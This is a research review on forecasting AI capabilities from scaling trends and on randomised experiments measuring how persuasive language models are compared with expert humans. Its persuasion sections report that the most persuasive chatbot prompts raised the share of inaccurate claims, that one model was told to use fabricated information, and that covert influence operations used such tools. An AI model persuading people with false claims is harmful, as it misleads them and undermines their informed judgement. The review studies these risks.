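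They then compared the direct formula with two versions of the two-step method. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and the two-step versions missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better but predicted the larger ones worse. The team attributes this to errors in the first step growing in the second, as in the four-choice example.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and training method fixed, chose popular benchmarks, and fitted only scores at least 5 points above guessing. When they trained models on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, so even their curves depended on the training data. Lourie and colleagues included tasks on which models had made little or no progress. Once scores on a task have started to rise, the direct formula seems to extrapolate well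 over a short distance, but nobody in this exchange showed how to predict when that rise will begin.

It is less certain how short the distance has to be. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted the pass rate of Pythia-12B, trained with about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, from progressively smaller models. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. This was one model family on one benchmark, but it suggests that OpenAI's forecast across a thousandfold gap in compute was an exception.

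### Compute curves and calendar trends

A compute curve estimates what a developer would gain by increasing only compute. A calendar trend plots the best results against release dates, so its slope includes the effects of everything developers changed between releases: more training compute, better algorithms and data, better post-training, and more computation at answer time.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used six benchmarks to estimate the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of training compute. They fitted S-shaped curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In mathematics, the curve kept moving up from one period to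 the next, so the top later models scored higher with the same compute. These checks covered only amounts of compute already in the data, so they show how stable the curves are over time but don't test whether the curves extend to larger models.

Zhang and colleagues also found that post-training matters more on some tasks than on others. Models without post-training were close to the best attainable score on a knowledge test but far below it on mathematics and instruction following.

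Models can score higher without further training if they use more computation when answering. Krajewski and colleagues let models make several attempts at a coding problem and counted a success if any attempt passed. The pass rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and more steeply on their logarithmic scale for models with more training compute. Ruan and colleagues found that asking models to write out their reasoning before answering also helped stronger models more. A curve fitted to single, immediate answers would miss both effects. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, by a forecaster who had used scaling trends to predict GPT-4, names the neglect of algorithmic advances as the method's biggest limitation.

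The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks AI capabilities over calendar time. The index combines many benchmarks on one scale, so it can keep measuring progress after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

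That trend doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Forethought puts annual growth in compute at fourfold and the annual gain from algorithms at threefold. At those rates, each tenfold increase in compute would add about 23 points if compute accounted for the whole 14-point annual gain, but about 13 if algorithms contributed their share. Using the first figure for a model with more compute but unchanged methods would then overestimate the gain by almost 80%, and by more if post-training and answer-time computation also contributed to the trend.

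METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, before a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. This measure has therefore also reached a ceiling, set by the tasks available, even though time has no upper limit.

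The forecast depends heavily on the fitted slope. Doubling every 89 days means growth of about 17-fold a year. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, or about eightfold growth a year, for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success. A forecaster who starts from 16 hours would expect the horizon a year later to be roughly 275 hours at the first rate and 128 at the second.

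A calendar trend works well for questions about the best model available on a future date, as long as developers keep increasing their inputs at the usual pace. If growth in compute slowed, the trend would overestimate that model's capabilities. A compute curve would account for the slowdown, but not for improvements in method.

### How wide a prior on a new task should be

The errors that Krajewski and colleagues report would justify a standard deviation of about 3 points for a forecast on a familiar benchmark, with an unchanged training method and less than ten times the compute. Few questions that interest forecasters meet all those conditions. A forecast needs a wider range if it involves a larger jump in compute, unknown post-training or an unfamiliar task.

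The forecaster also has to allow for the chance that scores on a new task won't follow a smooth curve. Suppose current models score 40% and a curve predicts 60% for the next one. The forecaster could start from the count by Lourie and colleagues and give 40% of the probability to a smooth rise, centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The other 60% would cover stalls, declines and jumps, centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The combined forecast has a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of about 17, more than three times as large as in the smooth case alone. The weights and the standard deviation of 20 are judgements, and results from a few more models on the task could change them quickly.

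If every model tested so far scores zero, the range should be lopsided, with most of the probability near zero and a long tail above it. The scores would be zero whether models were about to master the task or would fail it for years. For an outcome such as persuasion, which is measured by changes in people's opinions, the errors on question-answering and coding tests are only a rough guide to how wide the range should be.

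## What do experiments show about model scale and persuasion?

Larger models tend to be more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in scale adds only about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, and a change in post-training or prompting can add as much. Most of this evidence comes from three sets of randomised experiments by overlapping teams, with several members at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The first set tested single written messages, and the second tested conversations. The third compared chatbots with expert human persuaders and did not measure the effect of scale, but it helps explain why some models are more persuasive than others.

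All three report a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average agreement between people exposed to a persuasive message or conversation and a control group. Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100, so an effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5 points or that one person in ten moved by 50.

### Single messages from 24 models

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 25,982 US adults online in April and May 2024. Each participant gave an opinion on one of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or letting terminally ill patients end their lives. Beforehand, 75% read a message written by an AI model, 5% read one written by a person, and 20% read nothing.

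The team tested 22 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two closed models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The open models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. To keep post-training from distorting the comparison, the team trained every open model on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers. Each of the 24 models then wrote three messages of about 200 words for each position, 720 in all.

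The preregistered analysis fitted a logarithmic law:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln N − m)

N is the number of parameters, and m is the average of ln N across the models. The slope of 1.26 has a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.87. A tenfold increase in N adds 2.3 to ln N, so it raises the persuasive effect by about 2.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.3.

The slope is safer to reuse than the 5.77-point estimate. The paper describes 5.77 points as the effect of a model with 37.9 billion parameters, the average size in the sample. But the two closed models account for about two-thirds of that average, and 14 of the 24 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer. A line through 5.77 at 37.9 billion would give the smallest model an effect of about −2 points, so its messages would have moved readers away from the position they argued for. If the team centred the logarithm of model size on the average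 of the logarithms, as in the formula above, 5.77 points is the effect of a model with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

### How sharply do the returns diminish?

A gain of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size is half the average effect. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the closed models were only slightly more persuasive than models at most a tenth of their size.

Comparisons between individual models support the stronger claim. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than either closed model, although the line predicts a gap of about 4.7 points. But these comparisons are imprecise. About 350 readers were randomly assigned to each of the smallest models and about 2,400 to each closed model, so a real gap of two or three points could go undetected.

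Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted four other curves. The best of these was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of model size and so eventually levels off. Extended beyond the data, it predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The logarithmic line predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points instead.

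The data only weakly favour the flatter log-logistic curve over the logarithmic line. When the team left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the curve and 1.47 for the line. The team had not preregistered this comparison, and adding curvature to the preregistered line did not significantly improve the fit.

The developers of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have not published the models' sizes, so the team assumed 300 billion parameters for both. Unconfirmed reports put them at around 1.7 trillion. The lower figure makes the returns to scale look better, because a larger assumed size would spread the same persuasive effects over a longer range and flatten the curve. The main result held for assumed sizes up to and beyond 1 trillion. At 1.7 trillion, the two S-shaped curves fitted even better relative to the others.

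The paper reports no plateau near 70 billion parameters, although some summaries of the study describe one. The logarithmic line never levels off, and the log-logistic curve levels off gradually. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were already nearly as persuasive as the closed models. The experiment included no models between the largest open ones, which had about 70 billion parameters, and the closed models, so it could not have located a plateau in that range.

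### Why larger models wrote better messages

One possible reason is that small models often failed to do what the researchers asked. The researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated effect on readers, while persuasiveness rose steeply between average scores of 2.5 and 3. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not significantly predict how persuasive a model was.

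Once the team adjusted for this task-completion score, the association between model size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The two closed models already had perfect scores, so if task completion fully explains the association, increasing model size beyond theirs would not make models more persuasive.

The 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, concluded that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage. The published paper calls it a potential mediator, which is more defensible because the researchers did not assign task completion scores at random, and larger models may also have improved in other ways. The top score requires only coherent, relevant text, so the measure can't distinguish an adequate argument from an excellent one.

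The gain from size also varied by issue. The slope had a standard deviation of 0.87 across issues, or about 2 points per tenfold increase in model size, compared with an average gain of 2.9 points. Messages about privatising veterans' healthcare had large effects that grew with model size, while those about affirmative action had small effects that soon levelled off. A forecast about one issue should therefore have a wider range than a forecast about the average.

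The sample leaned liberal, Democratic and female, though the preprint argues that this would probably shift all the effects together without changing the shape of the curve. A more important limit is that nobody had trained the models to persuade. The preprint estimates a ceiling of roughly 12 points for single messages and warns that specialised training could raise it. It also suggests that larger models might have abilities that a 200-word message cannot show.

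### Conversations with 19 models

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, addressed both questions in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. According to the preprint, the experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Participants discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models that was instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

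Conversation persuaded people more than a single message. GPT-4o's effect was 2.9 points larger in conversation than when participants read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5's was 3.6 points larger. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that messages that encouraged deeper thought through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, so the advantage of conversation may depend on how it is set up.

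This time, the team measured scale by training compute, from about 7 × 10²¹ to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The published paper and the preprint give the same three slopes.

| Models included | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

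The open models give the cleanest estimate because their post-training used the same 100,000 examples of general conversation. The interval for the developer-trained models includes zero, but it also just includes 1.83, the gain seen in the open models, so on its own it is consistent with either result. In a direct comparison, the slope for the developer-trained models is an estimated 1.39 points lower than for the open models, with an interval of 0.11 to 2.72.

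The lower slope has at least two possible explanations. Returns to compute may shrink at the largest scales, where most of the closed models are, or differences in post-training may hide a gain. The experiment can't separate the two, because the largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the estimate for xAI's Grok-3. The compute figures for the closed models are also uncertain. The GPT-4.5 figure relies on industry insiders' suggestion that the model used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

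The results for individual models show how much post-training can matter. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the team believed both were the same scale. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1 points), which had an estimated 5 and 12 times as much compute, respectively.

In a direct test, the two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in compute would add on average, according to the pooled trend line. One round of post-training can therefore increase persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in compute. A typical round may add less, because 3.5 points was the largest post-training difference the team observed between frontier models.

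The slopes from the message and conversation experiments can't be compared directly, because the first is per tenfold increase in parameters and the second is per tenfold increase in compute. If developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, a model trained with ten times the compute is about 3.2 times larger. The message study's slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters would then equal 1.45 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the amount of data stays fixed, as it mostly did within the model families in that study, the slope is 2.9 points for compute too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation may bring greater returns to scale than single messages, but these slopes aren't enough to establish that.

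### Post-training, prompts and personalisation

The conversation experiments also tested several ways to make a model more persuasive without making it larger. In the table, the baseline is the persuasive effect without the change being tested.

| Change | Added effect | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most promising reply, open models | 2.32 points | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, developer-trained models | 0.63 points | 9.8 |
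| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 points | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 points | 8.5 |

To choose replies, the team trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Based on the slope for open models, getting the same gain from compute alone would take more than 40 times as much compute.

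Another method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Two methods built from the same kind of data therefore had very different results, so "post-training" is too broad a category for a forecast. The gain from choosing replies was also much smaller for developer-trained models. The team suggests that these models' drafts differ less from one another, so choosing among them helps less.

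Each chatbot also received one of eight prompts at random. Chatbots were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. They were less persuasive when told to use moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (extended, sympathetic conversation) than when told only to be as persuasive as they could.

For personalisation, the chatbots received information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, age, ideology and party. None of the personalisation methods added more than 1 point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no statistically significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers. The two results are compatible because a smaller experiment could easily miss a gain of less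 than half a point.

### Information and accuracy

The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce the most information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations and found that, across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among developer-trained models.

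This doesn't prove that the extra claims changed people's minds, because the team assigned the prompts at random but did not directly control the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone or the structure of its argument. If information is the main cause, though, a new model's persuasive effect will depend on how many relevant claims it makes in a conversation, and a forecaster can count those before anyone measures a change in opinion.

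More information often came with lower accuracy. An automated fact-checker, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate under the information prompt and 78% under a different one. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o's share of inaccurate claims was 12.5 percentage points higher than the older version's.

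Scale affected accuracy much as it affected persuasion. Larger open models made more accurate claims when post-training was the same, but larger developer-trained models were not consistently more accurate. GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of the much larger GPT-4.5.

The false claims may be a by-product of producing more information. When the team told one large open model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase. This is a weak test because the instruction changed accuracy so little. In the broader data, though, conditions with more inaccurate claims were also not more persuasive once the team accounted for the total number of claims.

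The team estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, post-training and personalisation would have an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, the estimate was 26.1 points, corrected from 26.5 in the preprint. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate. All the participants were in a paid survey, and it is unclear how many people would choose to have such a conversation in ordinary life.

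### Chatbots against expert humans

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that human ability is not a natural ceiling on AI persuasion, at least for conversations in text. A forecaster might have concluded otherwise from the 2024 experiment, in which no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

Four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three measured opinions on ten UK policy positions, and the fourth measured donations to charity. Participants were not told whether their conversation partner was a person or a machine. In the opinion experiments, the chatbots included GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and all used the information strategy that had worked best before.

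| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had several advantages. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The best performer could win £1,000, and every debater earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

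After the first experiment, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, reviewed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and saw what the AI would have said in their place. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). Across all the groups in the first two experiments, the highest estimated effect for any individual was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average.

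Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its lead. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the team held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the estimated gap between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

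Because the team assigned the restriction at random, it gives stronger evidence for the role of information than the earlier correlation did. Participants' ratings are consistent with this. They rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for how well it had understood them. However, the team limited speed and length together, so the result can't show which mattered more.

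Predictions based on scale depend on the source of this lead. Small models can also write long messages quickly, so producing many claims may not require larger models. Larger models may still choose better claims or keep a longer argument coherent. The experiment with experts did not test this, because it used only frontier chatbots and didn't vary scale.

The average AI effect here was 12.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the earlier conversation experiments and 5.8 for single messages. These figures don't show a trend in model ability because the experiments used different positions, prompts and control groups, and the single-message participants were American while the others were British. In 2025 and 2026, the researchers gave every chatbot the strongest known prompt, but they had spread the earlier conversations across eight prompts.

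The chat format may have put the humans at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The debaters' pace was about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster, so the AI's lead could be smaller in a spoken conversation. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, who might have trusted a friend or colleague more.

### From opinions to actions

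A change in opinion doesn't always lead to a change in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and actions were uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at producing political action. For the donation experiment, they therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what an individual gift to Save the Children could achieve. They compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

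In the first version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence relative to a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a gap of 10.8 pence. The latest version reports a gap of 14.7 pence and describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, up from nearly three times. The ratio is less reliable than the gap because the interval for the canvassers' effect in the first version was 0 to 12.8 pence. Decisions about £1 of survey money may also be a poor guide to decisions about larger gifts.

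The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations. This follow-up, which they had not preregistered, typically came 10 months after the conversation in the debaters' experiments and about 5 months after it in the others. A forecast of persuasive effect should therefore specify when the effect will be measured.

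The same paper cites *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, as evidence that chatbots can shift voters' preferences. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* describes uses in marketing and healthcare as well as politics. A slope measured on policy opinions may not apply to a choice of candidate, product or treatment.

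## Why is the persuasion curve hard to extrapolate?

Existing data don't show whether the persuasion curve will keep rising or is about to level off, and future models will differ from past ones in more than size. Diminishing returns per added parameter or unit of compute therefore don't establish that future models will be little more persuasive than today's, as is often inferred. That conclusion also requires that the curve continues past the largest models tested, that developers change nothing except scale, and that people encounter the models in the format researchers used. Even then, a gain measured in a paid survey may not carry over to an election or a fundraising campaign.

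### Three curves through the same data

Suppose researchers test five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and let x be the number of tenfold increases above the smallest. The persuasive effect could follow any of these curves:

- a logarithmic line, 4 + 1.6x
- a curve that levels off at 12 points, 12 / (1 + e^(−0.6(x − 1.15)))
- a curve that steepens, 4.2 + 1.2x + 0.1x²

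| Compute | Logarithmic line | Levels off | Steepens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 10,000 (largest model tested) | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| 100,000 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 15.0 |

The formulas are invented, but the line's slope is close to the slope in the conversation study. Across the five tested models, the other two curves stay within 0.3 points of the line. Between the largest model and one with 100 times its compute, the line rises another 3.2 points, the levelling curve 1.2 and the steepening curve 4.4.

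Real experiments can't detect differences of 0.3 points. In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4.5 to be 1.25 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (p = .004). That implies a standard error of about 0.4 points, even before allowing for differences in how developers trained the models.

The team checked the shape of its curve by comparing a straight line with a flexible curve. It left out one model at a time and predicted that model's effect from the others. The flexible curve was not significantly more accurate, so the team kept the line. This rule is sensible for describing data, but it favours the line whenever the difference in accuracy is not significant. Most of the omitted models also fell between smaller and larger models in the data, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy outside that range.

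The pooled line predicts a gain of 3.19 points for a model with 100 times the compute of the current frontier, with a range of 2.1 to 4.3 based on the interval around its slope. Fitting only the open models would give 3.7 points, and fitting only the developer-trained models would give 0.6, so the choice of models matters more than the sampling error. All of these figures assume that the curve does not bend.

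### Unknown sizes at the far end

The largest models influence an extrapolation most, and their developers keep their sizes secret. The message study assumed 300 billion parameters for its two closed models. If they had the rumoured 1.7 trillion instead, the part of the curve beyond the largest open model would span 1.37 orders of magnitude in size rather than 0.62, and its slope would be less than half as steep.

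Even a reliable leak of a model's parameter count might not be enough to place it on the curve, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* counts only those active parameters.

The conversation study's compute estimates have the same weakness. If the estimate for one closed model is off by a factor of three, its point on the graph moves sideways by about half the distance of a tenfold increase, which corresponds to 0.8 points of persuasion on the pooled line.

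### Why a perfect task score is not a ceiling

The 2024 preprint inferred an "imminent ceiling" partly because the two closed models already scored 3 out of 3 for task completion. But that score measures only basic competence, so a barrister and a capable schoolchild could both get full marks.

The later experiments show how much persuaders can differ above that threshold. The random online workers, elite debaters and chatbots in the expert study would presumably all have scored close to 3, but their persuasive effects were 4.7, 8.3 and 12.9 points.

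The task-completion result is still a reason to distrust the slope. If much of the measured gain came from small models learning to write coherent messages, the slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size overstates how much models that already write coherently would gain from further scale.

### Post-training changes along with size

Commercial models of different sizes also differ in their post-training, which affects persuasion too. This makes it hard to attribute a difference in persuasiveness between two models to scale.

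GPT-4.5 had an estimated 5.5 times the compute of GPT-4o. Comparing its persuasive effect with that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o implies a gain of 2.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, while comparing it with the March 2025 version implies a loss of 1.7 points. The sign of the trend therefore depends on which version of GPT-4o a forecaster uses.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that advances in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training than from scale. Their evidence is that two versions of GPT-4o, which they believed were equal in scale, differed by 3.50 points head to head, compared with the 3.19 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute. These numbers are too close to show which gain is larger, since the range for the prediction is 2.1 to 4.3, and the two versions differ by only 3.14 points when each is measured against the control group. Timing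 is a stronger argument for post-training, because OpenAI released the two versions less than eight months apart, whereas a hundredfold increase in compute would take more than three years even if compute grew fourfold every year.

A forecaster in 2024 had some reason to ignore post-training. Before the message experiment, the researchers ran a pilot with 2,325 people and four versions of Llama-2-7B. They had trained three of these on different public instruction datasets, and Meta had trained the fourth with its own much more extensive procedure. The researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness among the four. But the pilot tested only general-purpose training of one small model that wrote short messages, and its result turned out to be a poor guide to frontier models in conversation.

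The same prompt can also affect different developers' models differently. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the information prompt that had added 2.29 points in the conversation study. In an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 people, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who supported the chatbot's side by 12.7 percentage points with that prompt and by 17.1 with a plain one. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 did better with the information prompt, but by less than 2 points each, which could be chance.

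Older comparisons are too small to help much. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but it had only three to five entries for each. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reviews earlier work and ranks training method above size. In one of its examples, a system tuned to win donations reached a donation rate of 67% with models of at most 500 million parameters. A donation rate can't be plotted on the same curve as a change in agreement, so this example shows what a small specialised system can do but not what size would add.

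Future post-training could also reduce persuasion, for example if a developer trained its models to refuse political persuasion. The experiments showed little sign of such refusals. The closed models in the message study complied with every request, and Chen and colleagues report that all their chatbots did too.

### A new format starts a new curve

Moving from a written message to a conversation added 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. On the conversation study's pooled line, getting those gains from scale would have taken about 70 and 180 times as much compute, respectively. Even a perfect extrapolation of the message curve would have missed these gains, because they did not come from scale.

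*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites the more general argument that persuasion scores are not comparable between systems with different degrees of interactivity. A chatbot can respond to objections as they arise, which a written message cannot do, but it can also lose the listener's attention halfway through. A forecaster therefore needs a new starting level for each format, and probably a new slope. These studies measure neither for spoken conversation or for an assistant someone has used daily for a year.

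The preprint's 2024 estimate of a ceiling of about 12 points was for single messages from models without persuasion training. Chatbots in the expert study averaged 12.9 points. This doesn't refute the estimate, but anyone who had used it as a ceiling on AI persuasion in general would have been wrong.

### Why beating experts doesn't measure a return to scale

A return to scale is the difference in persuasiveness between a larger and a smaller model under the same conditions. The expert study instead compared frontier chatbots with people, so the chatbots' lead could come from an advantage that small models share.

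The revised version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives good reasons to suspect this. Restricting the AI to human speed and length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, more than the pooled line predicts from a hundredfold change in compute. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the logarithm of the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

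The team offers three possible explanations for why more claims persuade, and they have different implications for scale:

- Each claim may add a little persuasion, in which case any model that can write quickly gets most of the benefit.
- A long list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. A more capable model could perhaps find that argument sooner.
- People may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Better reasoning would then add little.

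The data don't distinguish between them.

If volume is the main cause of persuasion, human reading speed limits how persuasive AI can become. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Raising its claims from 12 to 37 added 4.2 points, so if persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. If claims stayed the same length, the person would have to read more than 400 words a minute and still find time to reply.

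Chen and colleagues also infer too much about capability from a comparison with human persuasion. On immigration, their chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and campaign material, so the team concludes that recent gains in general capability have made AI substantially more persuasive. That may well be right, but showing it would require testing old and new models in the same experiment, which the team did not do.

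### Attention and the 2026 midterms

Between September and November 2026, three commentators argued that laboratory results overstate AI's influence in the world. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading someone is the "easy" part, that getting their attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A chatbot conversation costs almost nothing, but the campaign still has to pay to reach each voter, so the total is only a quarter to a half lower. If a hundredfold increase in compute raised the average effect from 9.4 points to 12.6, and the cost of each conversation stayed the same, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $36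 and $56.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the US midterm elections. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message reported that 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the voters who replied had moved by the 12.9 points seen in the expert study, and nobody else had moved, the average shift among targeted voters would have been 0.22 points. Doubling the response rate would add another 0.22 points, compared with 0.05 points from a hundredfold increase in compute.

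His other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that spending, lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing from AI ads should have made Republicans beat their polls. But ads can't answer a voter's objections, so they are a poor test of what the conversation experiments measured. Many things besides advertising affect elections, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Polls that miss by four points also can't reveal an effect of 0.2 points. The midterm results are evidence against a large AI effect on the whole electorate, but they provide almost no evidence for or against a small one.

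Tadepalli also points to covert foreign campaigns. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This supports his argument that reach is the bottleneck, although OpenAI can report only on the operations it catches.

### Real donations and hidden persuasion

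Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. This conflicts less with the lab results than it seems to, because the experiments test one short conversation, while Linch's definition includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what large groups believe. Linch gives more weight to a general impression of AI's limited influence in the world than to the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

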